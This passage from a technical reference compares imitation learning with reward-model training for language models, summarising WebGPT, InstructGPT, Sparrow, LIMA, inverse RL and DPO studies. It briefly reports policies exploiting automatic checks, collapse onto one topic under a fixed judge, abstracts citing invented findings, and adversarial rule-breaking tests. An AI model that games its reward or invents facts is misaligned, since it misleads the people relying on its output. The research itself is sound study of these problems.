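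One of the right-or-wrong tasks was to identify working Python code. The researchers collected about 500,000 functions that came with tests, had their models write new versions, and ran the tests to sort these into correct and incorrect. They then generated 100 versions of each function in a separate test set and checked how often the top-ranked one worked. The preference model was trained on failed code as well as working code, but it was not significantly better at choosing than the behaviour-cloned model. With some models, picking from more candidates lowered the chance that the top-ranked version worked, because the preference model scored certain faulty versions too highly.

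Their explanation is that imitation cannot use ranked data well. A developer can train on only the best texts, which leaves little data, or on many texts of lower quality. A summary that was preferred over another may still be mediocre, and imitation trains the model to reproduce it. Imitation doesn't have this problem when the task is to write a correct function, because every example in the training set works.

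Similar experiments on mathematical problems are a possible exception to the code result, because they had found a benefit from training a model to recognise correct solutions. Askell and colleagues note that those experiments used thousands of times less data, and that their own imitation models were unusually strong because they had already been trained on a lot of Python.

Most conversation is more like summarisation than like code checked by unit tests, so the results on ranked data favour reward modelling for dialogue. This evidence is indirect, because a behaviour-cloned model isn't trained to rank answers and could write good ones while ranking other people's poorly. Askell and colleagues expected better preference models to produce better policies after reinforcement learning, but they did not train any such policies in this experiment.

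### Following instructions from customers

InstructGPT compares the two methods on a much wider range of requests. Ouyang and colleagues evaluated their models on prompts sent to OpenAI's service by customers who were absent from the training data. In the similar set of prompts used for reward modelling, about 46% asked for a piece of writing, 15% were questions and 8% were chat.

Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73.4% of the time, with a margin of error of 2 points. That is a score difference of 1.0, larger than either gain in WebGPT, and InstructGPT achieved it through PPO, without choosing among several answers. A separate group of labellers, who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test, had similar preferences, so the advantage did not come only from fitting the original labellers' tastes.

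Those labellers came from the same two suppliers, so they were not a representative sample of the public. In another test, the researchers split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of labellers in the remaining group 69.6%.

The comparison favoured SFT in one respect, because the researchers chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score, and a developer with only demonstrations would have had no reward model. They trained the SFT model for 16 passes over the demonstrations. Its loss on unseen demonstrations stopped improving after the first pass, but the score and people's ratings kept rising.

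In other respects, the comparison favoured PPO. The PPO model benefited from all the SFT training, plus the labellers' rankings and practice on further prompts. Labellers had written almost 90% of the prompts used for SFT, while customers had written about 80% of those used for the reward model and all of those used for PPO. The evaluation also used customers' prompts. Some of PPO's advantage may therefore come from more training on customers' prompts, which extra demonstrations on such prompts could also have provided.

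InstructGPT's results also test the method of adding and subtracting scores. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions. Against the SFT model, the FLAN version won 29.8% of comparisons and the T0 version 26.8%. If a single scale described the judges' preferences, InstructGPT would beat these two models 87% and 88% of the time, but in direct comparisons it won 78% and 79%. The gaps are about twice the reported margins of error. Win rates inferred through a third model can therefore exaggerate large differences, which is one more reason to treat the WebGPT exchange rate as approximate.

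Both fine-tuning stages used far less compute than pretraining. According to Ouyang and colleagues, SFT of the largest model used 4.9 petaflop/s-days and PPO used 60, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second sustained for a day. PPO used about 12 times as much compute as SFT, a difference that comparisons of labelling hours leave out.

The gains in truthfulness were smaller than the gains in preference. On TruthfulQA, human evaluators found small but significant improvements over GPT-3, except that the smallest model did slightly worse when its training also included pretraining text. According to the paper's acknowledgements, two colleagues noticed that TruthfulQA's automatic metrics had overstated the gains from PPO.

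### Anthropic's assistant and professional writers

Anthropic built its 2022 assistant without training it on human demonstrations. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) started from context distillation. Developers give a model a long prompt of example conversations and train a copy to give the same probabilities without the prompt. Askell and colleagues, who introduced the method for this purpose, used 14 invented conversations totalling about 4,600 words.

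Crowdworkers then talked to the assistant and chose between two replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful reply for the helpfulness data, while for the harmlessness data they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. The team trained reward models on these choices and optimised the policy against them. Later in the project, it repeated the cycle about once a week with new comparisons. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting models to the context-distilled one, but that model is a prompted baseline, not a model trained to imitate thousands of demonstrations.

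In a second test, Bai and colleagues compared their models with professional writers, whom they hired to compose nearly ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. They removed each conversation's final reply and had their best models write 17 replacements. Crowdworkers then compared the writer's reply with the replacement that the reward model ranked in the middle.

Crowdworkers preferred the model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness to the writers 56% of the time (about 57% in the paper's summary). They preferred the model trained only for helpfulness to the writers 51% of the time. This is surprising because the helpfulness-only model was more helpful in the team's other tests. Bai and colleagues suspect that the writers' prompts differed from the conversations crowdworkers usually had.

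The researchers advise caution about this result. Many of the prompts were easy, such as a request to explain fracking, and few resembled tasks that people would really need an assistant for. Taking the middle of the model's 17 replies also removed its worst attempts as well as its best, whereas each writer supplied only one reply. Crowdworkers could also miss errors. When asked about the origin of the word "gaol", the model made mistakes that the researchers thought most readers would need a reference work to detect.

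Nobody trained a model on the writers' conversations, so the experiment doesn't show how well a clone of the writers would have done. A perfect clone would have tied with them at 50%. The models trained on comparisons did at least that well, though the prompts were easy and the judges were crowdworkers.

### Supervised training on approved answers

SFT is a stronger baseline in DeepMind's question-answering systems, because their SFT data already reflected people's judgements of quality. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that answers questions from Google results and supports its answers with exact quotations.

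Menick and colleagues considered human demonstrations too expensive, so they gave the pretrained model a few examples in a prompt, generated tens of thousands of answers, and asked contractors which ones were good. They used only answers that were both plausible and supported by their quotations for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This is filtered SFT on a model's own answers rather than behaviour cloning. They then trained a reward model on comparisons, applied reinforcement learning, and repeated the whole cycle several times.

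When a reward model chose among many samples, raters judged GopherCite's answers plausible and supported for 80% of factual questions from Natural Questions and 67% of questions from "Explain Like I'm Five". If the system declined to answer the third of questions with the lowest reward model scores, the rates rose to 90% and 80% of the remaining questions. A policy trained only to imitate has no score designed for deciding when to decline, though developers could try its own probabilities. Menick and colleagues report that their comparison of reinforcement learning with SFT agrees with WebGPT's when a reward model picks the final answer.

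DeepMind's dialogue system Sparrow shows the same pattern in more detail. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) started with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and a prompt that showed it how to hold a conversation. Raters chose among candidate replies, most of them written by models. In other sessions, raters tried to make the system break one of 23 rules, such as not offering financial advice.

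For SFT, the team trained on replies that raters had preferred and on conversations in which the system had followed the rules. For reinforcement learning, it started from the SFT model and used two kinds of reward model, one for preferences and one for rules. At answer time, these reward models could also choose among several replies, some written after a web search and some without. On turns that needed facts, raters checked whether replies with quoted evidence were plausible and supported by it:

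| System | Plausible and supported | Replies rated |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 70% | 174 |
| SFT | 57% | 286 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 2 | 68% | 297 |
| Prompted model, best of 8 | 71% | 345 |
| SFT, best of 8 | 76% | 364 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 8 | 78% | 220 |

Using the reward models to choose among eight replies raised the SFT model's rate by 19 points. With the same selection step, the model trained by reinforcement learning was only 2 points ahead of the SFT model, a difference that could easily be chance with samples of this size. As in WebGPT, most of the benefit came from using the reward model at answer time.

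The low figure for SFT alone needs careful interpretation because it covers only replies for which the system showed evidence. The SFT model showed evidence on 84% of factual turns, compared with 70% for the prompted model, which may have skipped harder cases. Selection among eight replies also determines whether a search result is used at all, so part of the gain from selection comes from leaving out poor evidence. A supported reply can also be false if the source is wrong.

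On the other measures, reinforcement learning with best-of-8 was the best system overall. Raters preferred its replies to those of two prompted baselines more often than they preferred any other system's, and it broke the rules in 8% of conversations designed to make it do so. Both SFT and reinforcement learning reduced rule-breaking compared with the prompt alone.

Combining selection with reinforcement learning can have a clearer benefit when selection happens during training. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) trained models to answer questions with citations and tested them on three question datasets. Training on the best of several samples generally improved results more than reinforcement learning did, and using both was best. Both kinds of training helped less on questions whose answers were lists of names than on those with answers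 in full sentences. WebGPT, by contrast, trained its policy with PPO and then used the same reward model to select among the policy's answers at answer time.

### An agent in a simulated house

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team, shows what happens when an agent has stopped improving through imitation. The agent moves around a virtual house and handles objects. It answers a person's questions and follows their instructions, such as to put a tissue roll on the bathtub. The team first trained it by BC on recordings of two people interacting in this way.

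Whole sessions differed too much for people to compare, so raters watched recordings and marked moments when the agent moved towards or away from its goal. They supplied about 5.1 million marks on 365,000 sessions. Each mark served as a comparison between two moments in the same session, and after a positive mark the later moment counted as better. The team trained a reward model on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, and rewarded the agent for raising the model's score from one step to the next. BC continued alongside reinforcement learning.

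On a test of placing one object next to another, behaviour cloning (BC) stopped improving after about 700,000 updates. Adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate. The combined method also beat BC on five other tests, including counting objects and naming colours, and outperformed a BC agent with more than twice as many parameters. When people gave the agent trained with both methods live instructions and judged the results, it succeeded about 92% as often as people did in the same role.

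The plateau rules out the explanation that the clone just needed longer training. More demonstrations might still have helped, but the team did not report a comparison in which they used the raters' time to collect them instead. The agent's task also differs from a chatbot's. Moving through a house involves long sequences of actions, where small errors can accumulate, and the reward model could mark the exact moment when something went wrong. During reinforcement learning, the agent received replayed human instructions, so the person could not respond to what it did, and it got no practice at asking a clarifying question and using the answer.

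### A thousand careful demonstrations

The best-known case for demonstrations is *LIMA*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 prompts and answers, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. They selected most of the examples from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote many of the others themselves in a consistent style. They hypothesised that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use.

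"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" compared LIMA, a model trained on demonstrations, with commercial models on 300 prompts. Judges found LIMA's answers equal to or better than those of OpenAI's DaVinci003 in 65% of cases, Google's Bard in 58% and GPT-4 in 43%. These figures count every tie as a success for LIMA. With ties counted as half, its win rates were about 55%, 46% and 31%. LIMA still did better than DaVinci003, which had been trained with human feedback, but by less than the 65% figure suggests.

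The systems also differed in their pretraining, size and fine-tuning data, so no comparison among them isolates the effect of a reward model. The experiment shows that fine-tuning on 1,000 well-chosen answers can turn a strong pretrained model into a fairly good assistant. To show that preference comparisons add little after such fine-tuning, Zhou and colleagues would have had to train LIMA itself against a reward model and find no gain.

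Other results suggest that the claim has limits. Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its style much more readily than its factual accuracy, and that crowdworkers often missed the difference. This supports LIMA's account of what fine-tuning teaches, but it also casts doubt on preference judgements as proof that a model is good enough. WebGPT's behaviour-cloned model was still improving as its training data reached about 6,000 demonstrations, although it had to learn to use a browser as well as to answer questions. Some developers also still use large datasets. Tülu 3 used about a million examples in its SFT stage alone.

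Experiments from 2025 and 2026 still show gains from a preference stage after extensive SFT. Malik and colleagues (2025) found that DPO raised a policy's average score on nine tasks by about 6 points, and that PPO with a suitable reward model did about as well. Several of those tasks have checkable answers, so the average only partly measures open-ended writing.

Rufus-Air, Amazon's 2026 training sequence, gives a more relevant figure. Its creative-writing win rate rose from 39% to 53% during RLHF, which is a gain of 0.57 in score if the opponent was the same both times. That is between the gains from PPO and best-of-64 in WebGPT. However, a language model judged the responses, and the policy had already gone through six stages of reinforcement learning on other skills. Both results concern what preference training adds to a finished SFT model. Neither experiment trained a second copy of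 that model on an equivalent amount of new human-written answers, so neither tests which method makes better use of people's time.

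## Why a reward model can lead to better answers than imitation

Models trained with RLHF have mostly beaten behaviour-cloned (BC) ones, but the two differ in both data and method. RLHF uses comparisons as well as demonstrations. It also fits a reward and then optimises the policy against it, whereas BC fits the policy to the data directly. Either difference could lead to better answers. Combining the two choices gives four kinds of training:

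| Data | Fit the policy directly | Fit a reward, then optimise the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | BC | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Comparisons | DPO | RLHF |

WebGPT and InstructGPT compared BC with RLHF, which are in opposite corners of the table, so their results can't show how much of the gain came from the comparisons and how much from the reward. Experiments within one row hold the data fixed and change only the method.

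### Rewards learned from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from examples of good behaviour and then training a policy to maximise it. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) argues that demonstrations can be more informative than preferences on personal or open-ended tasks, which is a reason to look for better ways of using them. Developers often train a discriminator, a model that distinguishes demonstrations from the policy's answers, and reward the policy for answers that the discriminator classifies as demonstrations. They retrain the discriminator as the policy improves.

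Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, used a language model as the discriminator, or judge. It reads a question and a final answer and gives the probability that the answer came from the reference set. This probability is the policy's reward. The policy reasons in writing before it answers, but the judge sees only the answer. They tested the method on three tasks whose answers a program can check:

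| Training | Multiplying four-digit numbers | Arithmetic puzzles in Python | Chemical structure to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the reference answers | 0.5% | 44.9% | 94.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, program's check as reward | 93.8% | 85.8% | 67.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, small judge | 86.1% | 71.8% | 77.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, large judge | 94.9% | 87.8% | 81.6% |

SFT's 0.5% is weak evidence against imitation in general, because the reference answers contained no reasoning. They trained the model to state a product immediately, while the other models could work it out first. On the chemistry task, where reasoning seems to matter less, SFT did best. Training with the judge also worked better there than training with the program's check, possibly because the check gives every wrong answer the same reward. When all the answers to a prompt are wrong, the policy learns nothing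 from the check, but a judge can still score a nearly correct answer above a wild guess.

Bou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to write abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grant proposals from their titles, a task without a checkable answer. Evaluators who had or were studying for a biomedical PhD saw a real and a generated abstract and tried to pick out the generated one. The trained model fooled them 55% of the time (±9 points), compared with 44% for the same model before training and 37% for the best of three leading commercial models. An SFT version was tested only on language-model judges. It fooled them 4% of the time, compared with 35% for the model trained by reinforcement learning. These rates measure how closely the generated abstracts resemble real ones and don't measure their quality. Some of the abstracts cited preliminary findings that the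 model must have invented, since it had only a title to work from.

The judge has to keep learning, because a model trained against a fixed judge can end up writing almost entirely about one topic. In a related test on research-paper abstracts, Bou and colleagues used a fixed Claude Haiku judge and told it that the real abstracts were biomedical. By the end of training, 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters.

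Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, used a much simpler discriminator. It sees only eight features of an answer: its length, its mix of topics, and another model's ratings of how helpful and harmless it is. GPT-5.1 wrote demonstrations for adult and child users. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on them and had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare its answers with those of the original model. Unlike the other win rates in this reference, these leave out ties:

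| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| Learned reward only | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| SFT, then learned reward | 85.8% | 65.5% |

The learned reward beat SFT on its own when there were few demonstrations, but with plenty of them it worked better as an addition to SFT than as a replacement. The ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness add a judgement from outside the demonstrations, which could explain the gains. However, the win rate fell to 73.8% when Wiliński and colleagues optimised those two ratings directly after SFT, so the demonstrations were useful for learning how to weigh the features against each other.

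A reward can even come from the SFT model itself. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that minimising the SFT loss is equivalent to a particular form of inverse reinforcement learning. They recover a reward for each token by comparing the finished SFT model with a checkpoint saved halfway through its training:

reward for token t = log π_SFT(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log π_half(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

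A token gets a positive reward if the second half of SFT made it more likely. Li and colleagues trained the SFT model on this reward, using the same 100,000 prompts as before. Across four models and three benchmarks, GPT-4o rated the resulting model's answers above the SFT model's 55% to 67% of the time. Without the halfway checkpoint, the rates were only 40% to 51%. The reward is then just the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive, so extra tokens can only lower the total and the policy learns to write short answers.

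*Self-Rewarding PPO* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses the pretrained model in place of the halfway checkpoint and scores whole answers. On Mistral 7B, this method raised the average score over four benchmarks from 30.0 to 32.4. Extending SFT from two passes to six lowered the average to 24.2, so the gain did not come simply from training for longer. But the reinforcement learning stage also used prompts, without demonstrations, that the SFT model had not been trained on.

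Training on a policy's own samples doesn't always add anything to SFT. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) treats each demonstration as preferred to an answer the policy wrote, and trains the policy on these pairs with a loss like DPO's. Swamy and colleagues prove that with a linear loss instead of the usual logistic one, SPIN's average update to the policy is the same as SFT's. The policy's probabilities always add up to 1, so pushing down its own samples in proportion to how often it produces them has no net effect. With the logistic loss, SPIN beat SFT 51% to 59% of the time in Li and colleagues' experiments.

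Other researchers use demonstrations to train models to reason. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) infers a reward for each step of an expert's written reasoning. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) combines a discriminator with a check by a program. The resulting policies were as accurate as those trained on the check alone, but their style was closer to the demonstrations, their answers were more varied and they exploited the check less. Training was unstable, which is common when a policy and the model that scores it learn together.

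Overall, these experiments suggest that training with a learned reward can produce better answers than imitation from the same demonstrations, especially when it follows SFT. The evidence is weaker for human demonstrators, because models wrote the demonstrations in two of the main comparisons and models judged most of the results.

### The ceiling argument

The usual case for comparisons over demonstrations is that imitation has a ceiling:

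1. A clone can at best match the people it copies.
2. People can judge answers better than they can write them.
3. Training on people's judgements can therefore take a model further than training on their answers.

Nakano and colleagues gave a version of this argument for collecting comparisons in WebGPT. Zeng and colleagues likewise attribute part of RLHF's advantage to the reward model guiding the policy towards good answers that go beyond the demonstrations.

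Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove a version of the first premise in *Transcendence* (2024). A perfect clone of several writers gives each answer as often as the writers do on average. Its expected reward is therefore the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best writer's. The proof assumes that every writer is equally likely to answer any given prompt and that the software samples from the clone's probabilities without altering them.

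Sampling at a lower temperature breaks the second assumption, because it favours answers that are already common. Whether this helps depends on how the writers go wrong. Suppose 40% of writers answer a question correctly. In one case, the others scatter evenly over six different wrong answers. In the other, they all share a misconception and give the same wrong answer. The clone is then correct at these rates:

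| Sampling temperature | Independent errors | Shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

At a temperature near zero, the clone in effect gives the most common answer among its writers. That answer is correct if the writers' errors are independent, even if most of them were wrong, but it is wrong if they share a misconception.

Zhang and colleagues showed the benefit of voting in chess. They trained small transformers to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess, with no reward for winning. One model was trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, and another on games between players rated up to 1300. At a temperature near zero, both played at a rating of about 1500. Most of the advantage came from much better moves in a small share of positions, which fits the idea that weak players blunder occasionally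 and in different places from one another. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not play better than those players. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its less diverse data.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with facts. They simulated 100 experts writing about fictional people and places. Each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. A GPT-2 model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most probable token. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to the experts' 20%.

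Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often share misconceptions, so real errors are rarely independent. A clone can still outperform every writer if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer each answer only questions in their own field. A clone can then answer both medical and legal questions, while each writer can answer only one kind. The clone outperforms them even at a temperature of 1, because the proof also assumes that every writer is equally likely to answer any prompt, which is false here. A developer could get this benefit by sending each prompt to a specialist, but not by having labellers answer whatever prompt comes next.

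The ceiling is therefore not a strict limit, although voting is less useful for dialogue than for chess. There are few ways to write a chess move or a short fact, so votes for the same answer add up, but two long answers rarely match word for word. Clones can also fall short of the ceiling, as WebGPT's appears to have done. The evidence that a WebGPT model exceeded the ceiling is the best-of-64 model's 56% win rate against the demonstrators.

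There is less evidence for the second premise. It clearly holds for the simulated backflip that Christiano and colleagues trained, because people could recognise a backflip even though they could never have steered the robot through one. Bou and colleagues take a similar view of science, where an expert may quickly recognise a well-designed experimental protocol. But long factual answers are hard to judge, as WebGPT's slow and noisy comparisons showed. To test the premise directly, the same people could write answers to some questions and choose between answers to others, and specialists could grade the written and chosen answers.

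Training on comparisons can work under a weaker condition, which is that labellers are right more often than wrong when they compare the policy's answers. In the example of the shared misconception, the clone gives the correct answer 40% of the time. If it answers twice, both answers are correct 16% of the time and exactly one is correct 48% of the time. Suppose labellers pick the correct answer from such a mixed pair 75% of the time. Keeping their choice raises the share of correct answers to 16% + 48% × 0.75 = 52%. A reward model that has learned the majority view always picks the correct answer from a mixed pair, which raises the share to 64%.

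Imitation also can't correct a misconception that most writers share. If only 40% of people write the correct answer, lowering the sampling temperature makes the clone worse, and raising it only makes the choice between the two answers more random. Comparisons can correct the misconception if most labellers recognise the correct answer when they see it next to the wrong one. If only 40% of labellers pick the correct answer from such a pair, keeping their choices lowers the share of correct answers to 35%, and choosing with a reward model that has learned the majority view lowers it to 16%. Labellers therefore need something the writers lacked, such as the quoted sources shown in WebGPT.

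### Why a reward model should add nothing

Even if comparisons are better data than demonstrations, a developer could fit the policy to them directly, as DPO does. Swamy and colleagues set out the argument that a reward model should make no difference. The data processing inequality is a theorem that processing data can't add information about its source. A reward model fitted to comparisons therefore contains no more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do. The policy writes new answers during reinforcement learning, but the reward model scores them, so this step adds no new human judgement.

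Their proof that the two methods can have the same optimum is simplest without a reference policy, when each answer's score is the logarithm of its probability. Suppose that fitting a policy π̂ directly to the comparisons minimises the Bradley–Terry loss. If a separate reward model can represent exactly the same scores, it minimises the same loss over the same set of functions, so it ends up with the reward log π̂(y | x). The second stage then looks for the policy π with the highest reward plus entropy:

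average of log π̂(y | x) − average of log π(y | x) = −KL(π ‖ π̂)

Both averages are over answers from π. The best possible value is zero, which is reached when π and π̂ are the same, so the second stage only recovers the policy that direct fitting already found. This holds regardless of how many comparisons there are or which answers they cover. The same reasoning applies to DPO, given a reference policy and a few further assumptions.

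### An experiment in which the reward model helped anyway

Swamy and colleagues then tested this prediction on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They built the reward model from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy and trained it on the same set of about 93,000 human comparisons. They also used DPO for both methods, so that a difference between training algorithms couldn't explain the results.

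For offline training, the researchers applied DPO to the human comparisons. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post and the reward model ranked them. The researchers then applied DPO to comparisons between the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries of each post, with the same settings and number of steps.

With GPT-4o as the judge, online training had a win rate about 10 to 12 percentage points higher than offline training, and the gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the human comparisons. A reward model could also improve a policy already trained with offline DPO on the same comparisons, without any new human data.

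Swamy and colleagues considered five explanations and found reasons to doubt that any of them was sufficient:

| Possible explanation | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| The policy's own answers are more informative | A reward model fitted to the old comparisons labels them, so they contain no new human judgements |
| Offline DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference policy | Both methods used the same regularisation, and in other studies adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not close the gap |
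| Online training is an easier optimisation problem | Both used the same algorithm, and nearly tripling the online data with extra prompts barely raised the win rate |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | A reward model still improved the DPO policy when all the training summaries came from one SFT model |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers | They were also more accurate on familiar kinds of answers, which this explanation leaves unexplained |

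Swamy and colleagues built three scorers from the same network and trained them on the same comparisons. The first, an ordinary reward model, gave the whole answer one score. The second added up the log-probabilities of the tokens, and the third did the same relative to a reference policy, as DPO does. On held-out comparisons, the ordinary reward model predicted people's choices best and the DPO scorer worst. The scorers ranked in the same order when the researchers used them for best-of-n with large n. This suggests that, with equal data, a score for a whole answer was easier to learn than one built from token probabilities.

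### A simple judge and a good writer

One proposed explanation is that judging is often simpler than generating. In a maze, for example, judging a path only requires checking that it reaches the exit without passing through a wall, which a model can learn from a modest number of examples. A policy that walks the maze has to turn the right way at every point, so its training data must cover every point.

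Writing has a similar structure. When DPO makes an opening word more likely, it in effect rates how good the answers that begin with that word could be, which depends on every possible continuation. An ordinary reward model scores the finished answer, so it doesn't have to account for possible continuations.

The equivalence theorem still holds, but it describes what the two methods would find with exact optimisation over the same set of functions. Swamy and colleagues suggest that in practice neural networks learn simple functions from less data than complicated ones. Training a reward model first therefore tends to produce a simple reward, and reinforcement learning then needs to consider only policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Direct fitting searches among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons equally well but are not optimal for any simple reward. The reward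 model therefore makes better use of limited data, although it adds no information.

This is close to Ng and Russell's original argument for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, that a reward can be a simpler description of a task than the behaviour that earns it. This idea could also help explain why rewards recovered from demonstrations improve SFT models already trained on the same demonstrations.

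If the explanation is right, a small reward model should be able to judge summaries by a larger policy. In best-of-n sampling, reward models much smaller than the policy did almost as well as those of the same size, and much larger ones were not noticeably better.

If the explanation is right, online training should also lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues designed two such tasks. In the first, summaries could have only two words, which left almost nothing to plan. GPT-4o supplied the training comparisons and judged the results. After offline DPO, a round of online training raised the win rate by at most about 1 point.

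The second task kept summaries at their normal length but scored quality by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written reference summary. A model can compute this score only if it can reproduce the reference summary, in which case it can output that summary as its answer. Online training again did not improve the score. A second pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so the policy had not already reached its maximum.

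### Objections to the simple-judge explanation

The test with summaries from a single SFT model doesn't entirely support the explanation. Judging a summary was still as easy as before, but online training from the SFT model only matched offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues expected this, since the reward model was relabelling the same kind of summaries that GPT-4o had already labelled. But it suggests that part of online training's usual advantage over offline DPO comes from training on the policy's own answers, which a later section covers. The two-word task is evidence against this. Its training comparisons were between GPT-4o's summaries, so online training was the first time the policy trained on its own answers, and it still gained almost nothing. However, two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement.

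The results on data size are also inconclusive. If the explanation is right, the gap should disappear with unlimited comparisons, because the data would determine the right policy completely. In the experiment, the gap did not shrink as the number of comparisons grew. Swamy and colleagues reply that 93,000 comparisons are probably far too few, and that more data may lead to a more complicated reward model that is still simpler than its best policy. This is plausible, but it would make the prediction hard to refute with any dataset of realistic size.

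Results on judge size conflict too. Bou and colleagues found that larger judges consistently produced better policies, and on some tasks the judge had to be much larger than the policy to work as well as a program that checked the answers. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict. Their judge had to assess a product of two four-digit numbers in a single token, without working, while the policy could calculate step by step. Judging was therefore arguably harder than generating, yet the learned reward still worked very well. This means that the ease of judging can't be the only reason that optimising a learned reward helps, and in this case the chance to practise reasoning probably mattered more.

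Swamy and colleagues tested models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on variants of one task, summarisation. They expect online training to have a greater advantage in long conversations and agent tasks, which need more planning, but did not test this.

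## How demonstrations can teach a model to invent facts

The ceiling argument is about demonstrators who know too little. In a 2023 lecture at Berkeley, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that demonstrators who know more than the model can also cause problems, because behaviour cloning can then teach the model to invent facts. He also argued that reinforcement learning can teach it when to withhold an answer.

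### The knowledge mismatch

The Decoder reported two examples from Schulman, both questions about films. A fine-tuning dataset might include a question about the genre of *Star Wars*, with the answer "Sci-Fi". The pretrained model already has this fact, so the example trains it to answer with facts it has. The dataset might also include a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off, with the answer "Solo". If that film was missing from the pretraining text, the example trains the model to produce a name when it doesn't have the fact. Both demonstrations are correct, and the person writing them usually can't tell which facts the model has.

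Demonstrations can also teach a model to withhold knowledge it has. If a demonstrator writes "I'm not sure" in response to a question the model could answer correctly, the model learns to say the same. Schulman also expected problems when another model writes the demonstrations, because a small model that copies ChatGPT's answers has less knowledge than ChatGPT to support them.

The behaviour cloning loss trains a model to guess when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose demonstrators look up people's birthdays and always give a date. For a person the model knows nothing about, the loss is lowest when the model spreads its probability over all 365 dates. "I don't know" gets almost none because no demonstrator wrote it. The model then states a random date as confidently as a demonstrator who had looked it up.

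### When to answer and when to decline

A reward can make guessing costly. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average. This is above zero only when

p > c / (1 + c)

At c = 0 the model should always guess. At c = 1 it should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, at c = 3 only when more than 75% likely, and at c = 9 only when more than 90% likely.

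A demonstration can't follow this rule, because its text is the same whichever model trains on it. Imagine a model that would be right 90% of the time on half of its questions and 20% of the time on the other half. At c = 3, its average scores are:

| Policy | 90% questions | 20% questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of a writer who always answers | 0.6 | −2.2 | −0.8 |
| Clone of a writer who declines half of each kind | 0.3 | −1.1 | −0.4 |
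| Always declines | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers only above the 75% threshold | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |

Both clones do worse than a model that never answers. Training with a reward avoids the problem because the reward scores the model's own answer, whose correctness depends on what the model knows. But this works only if the model has some internal sign of whether it knows an answer, and if the training reward penalises errors more than declining to answer.

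### Fine-tuning on new facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether training on unknown facts does harm. (A hallucination is a plausible but false statement.) They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and short questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. Before fine-tuning, they sampled 170 answers to each question, using different worked examples in the prompt. If none was correct, they classed the fact as unknown, which happened for 36% of the questions. They divided the remaining facts by how reliably the model got them right, then trained on equal-sized sets from each group:

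| Facts in the training set | Test accuracy at the best stopping point | Test accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on well-known facts after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

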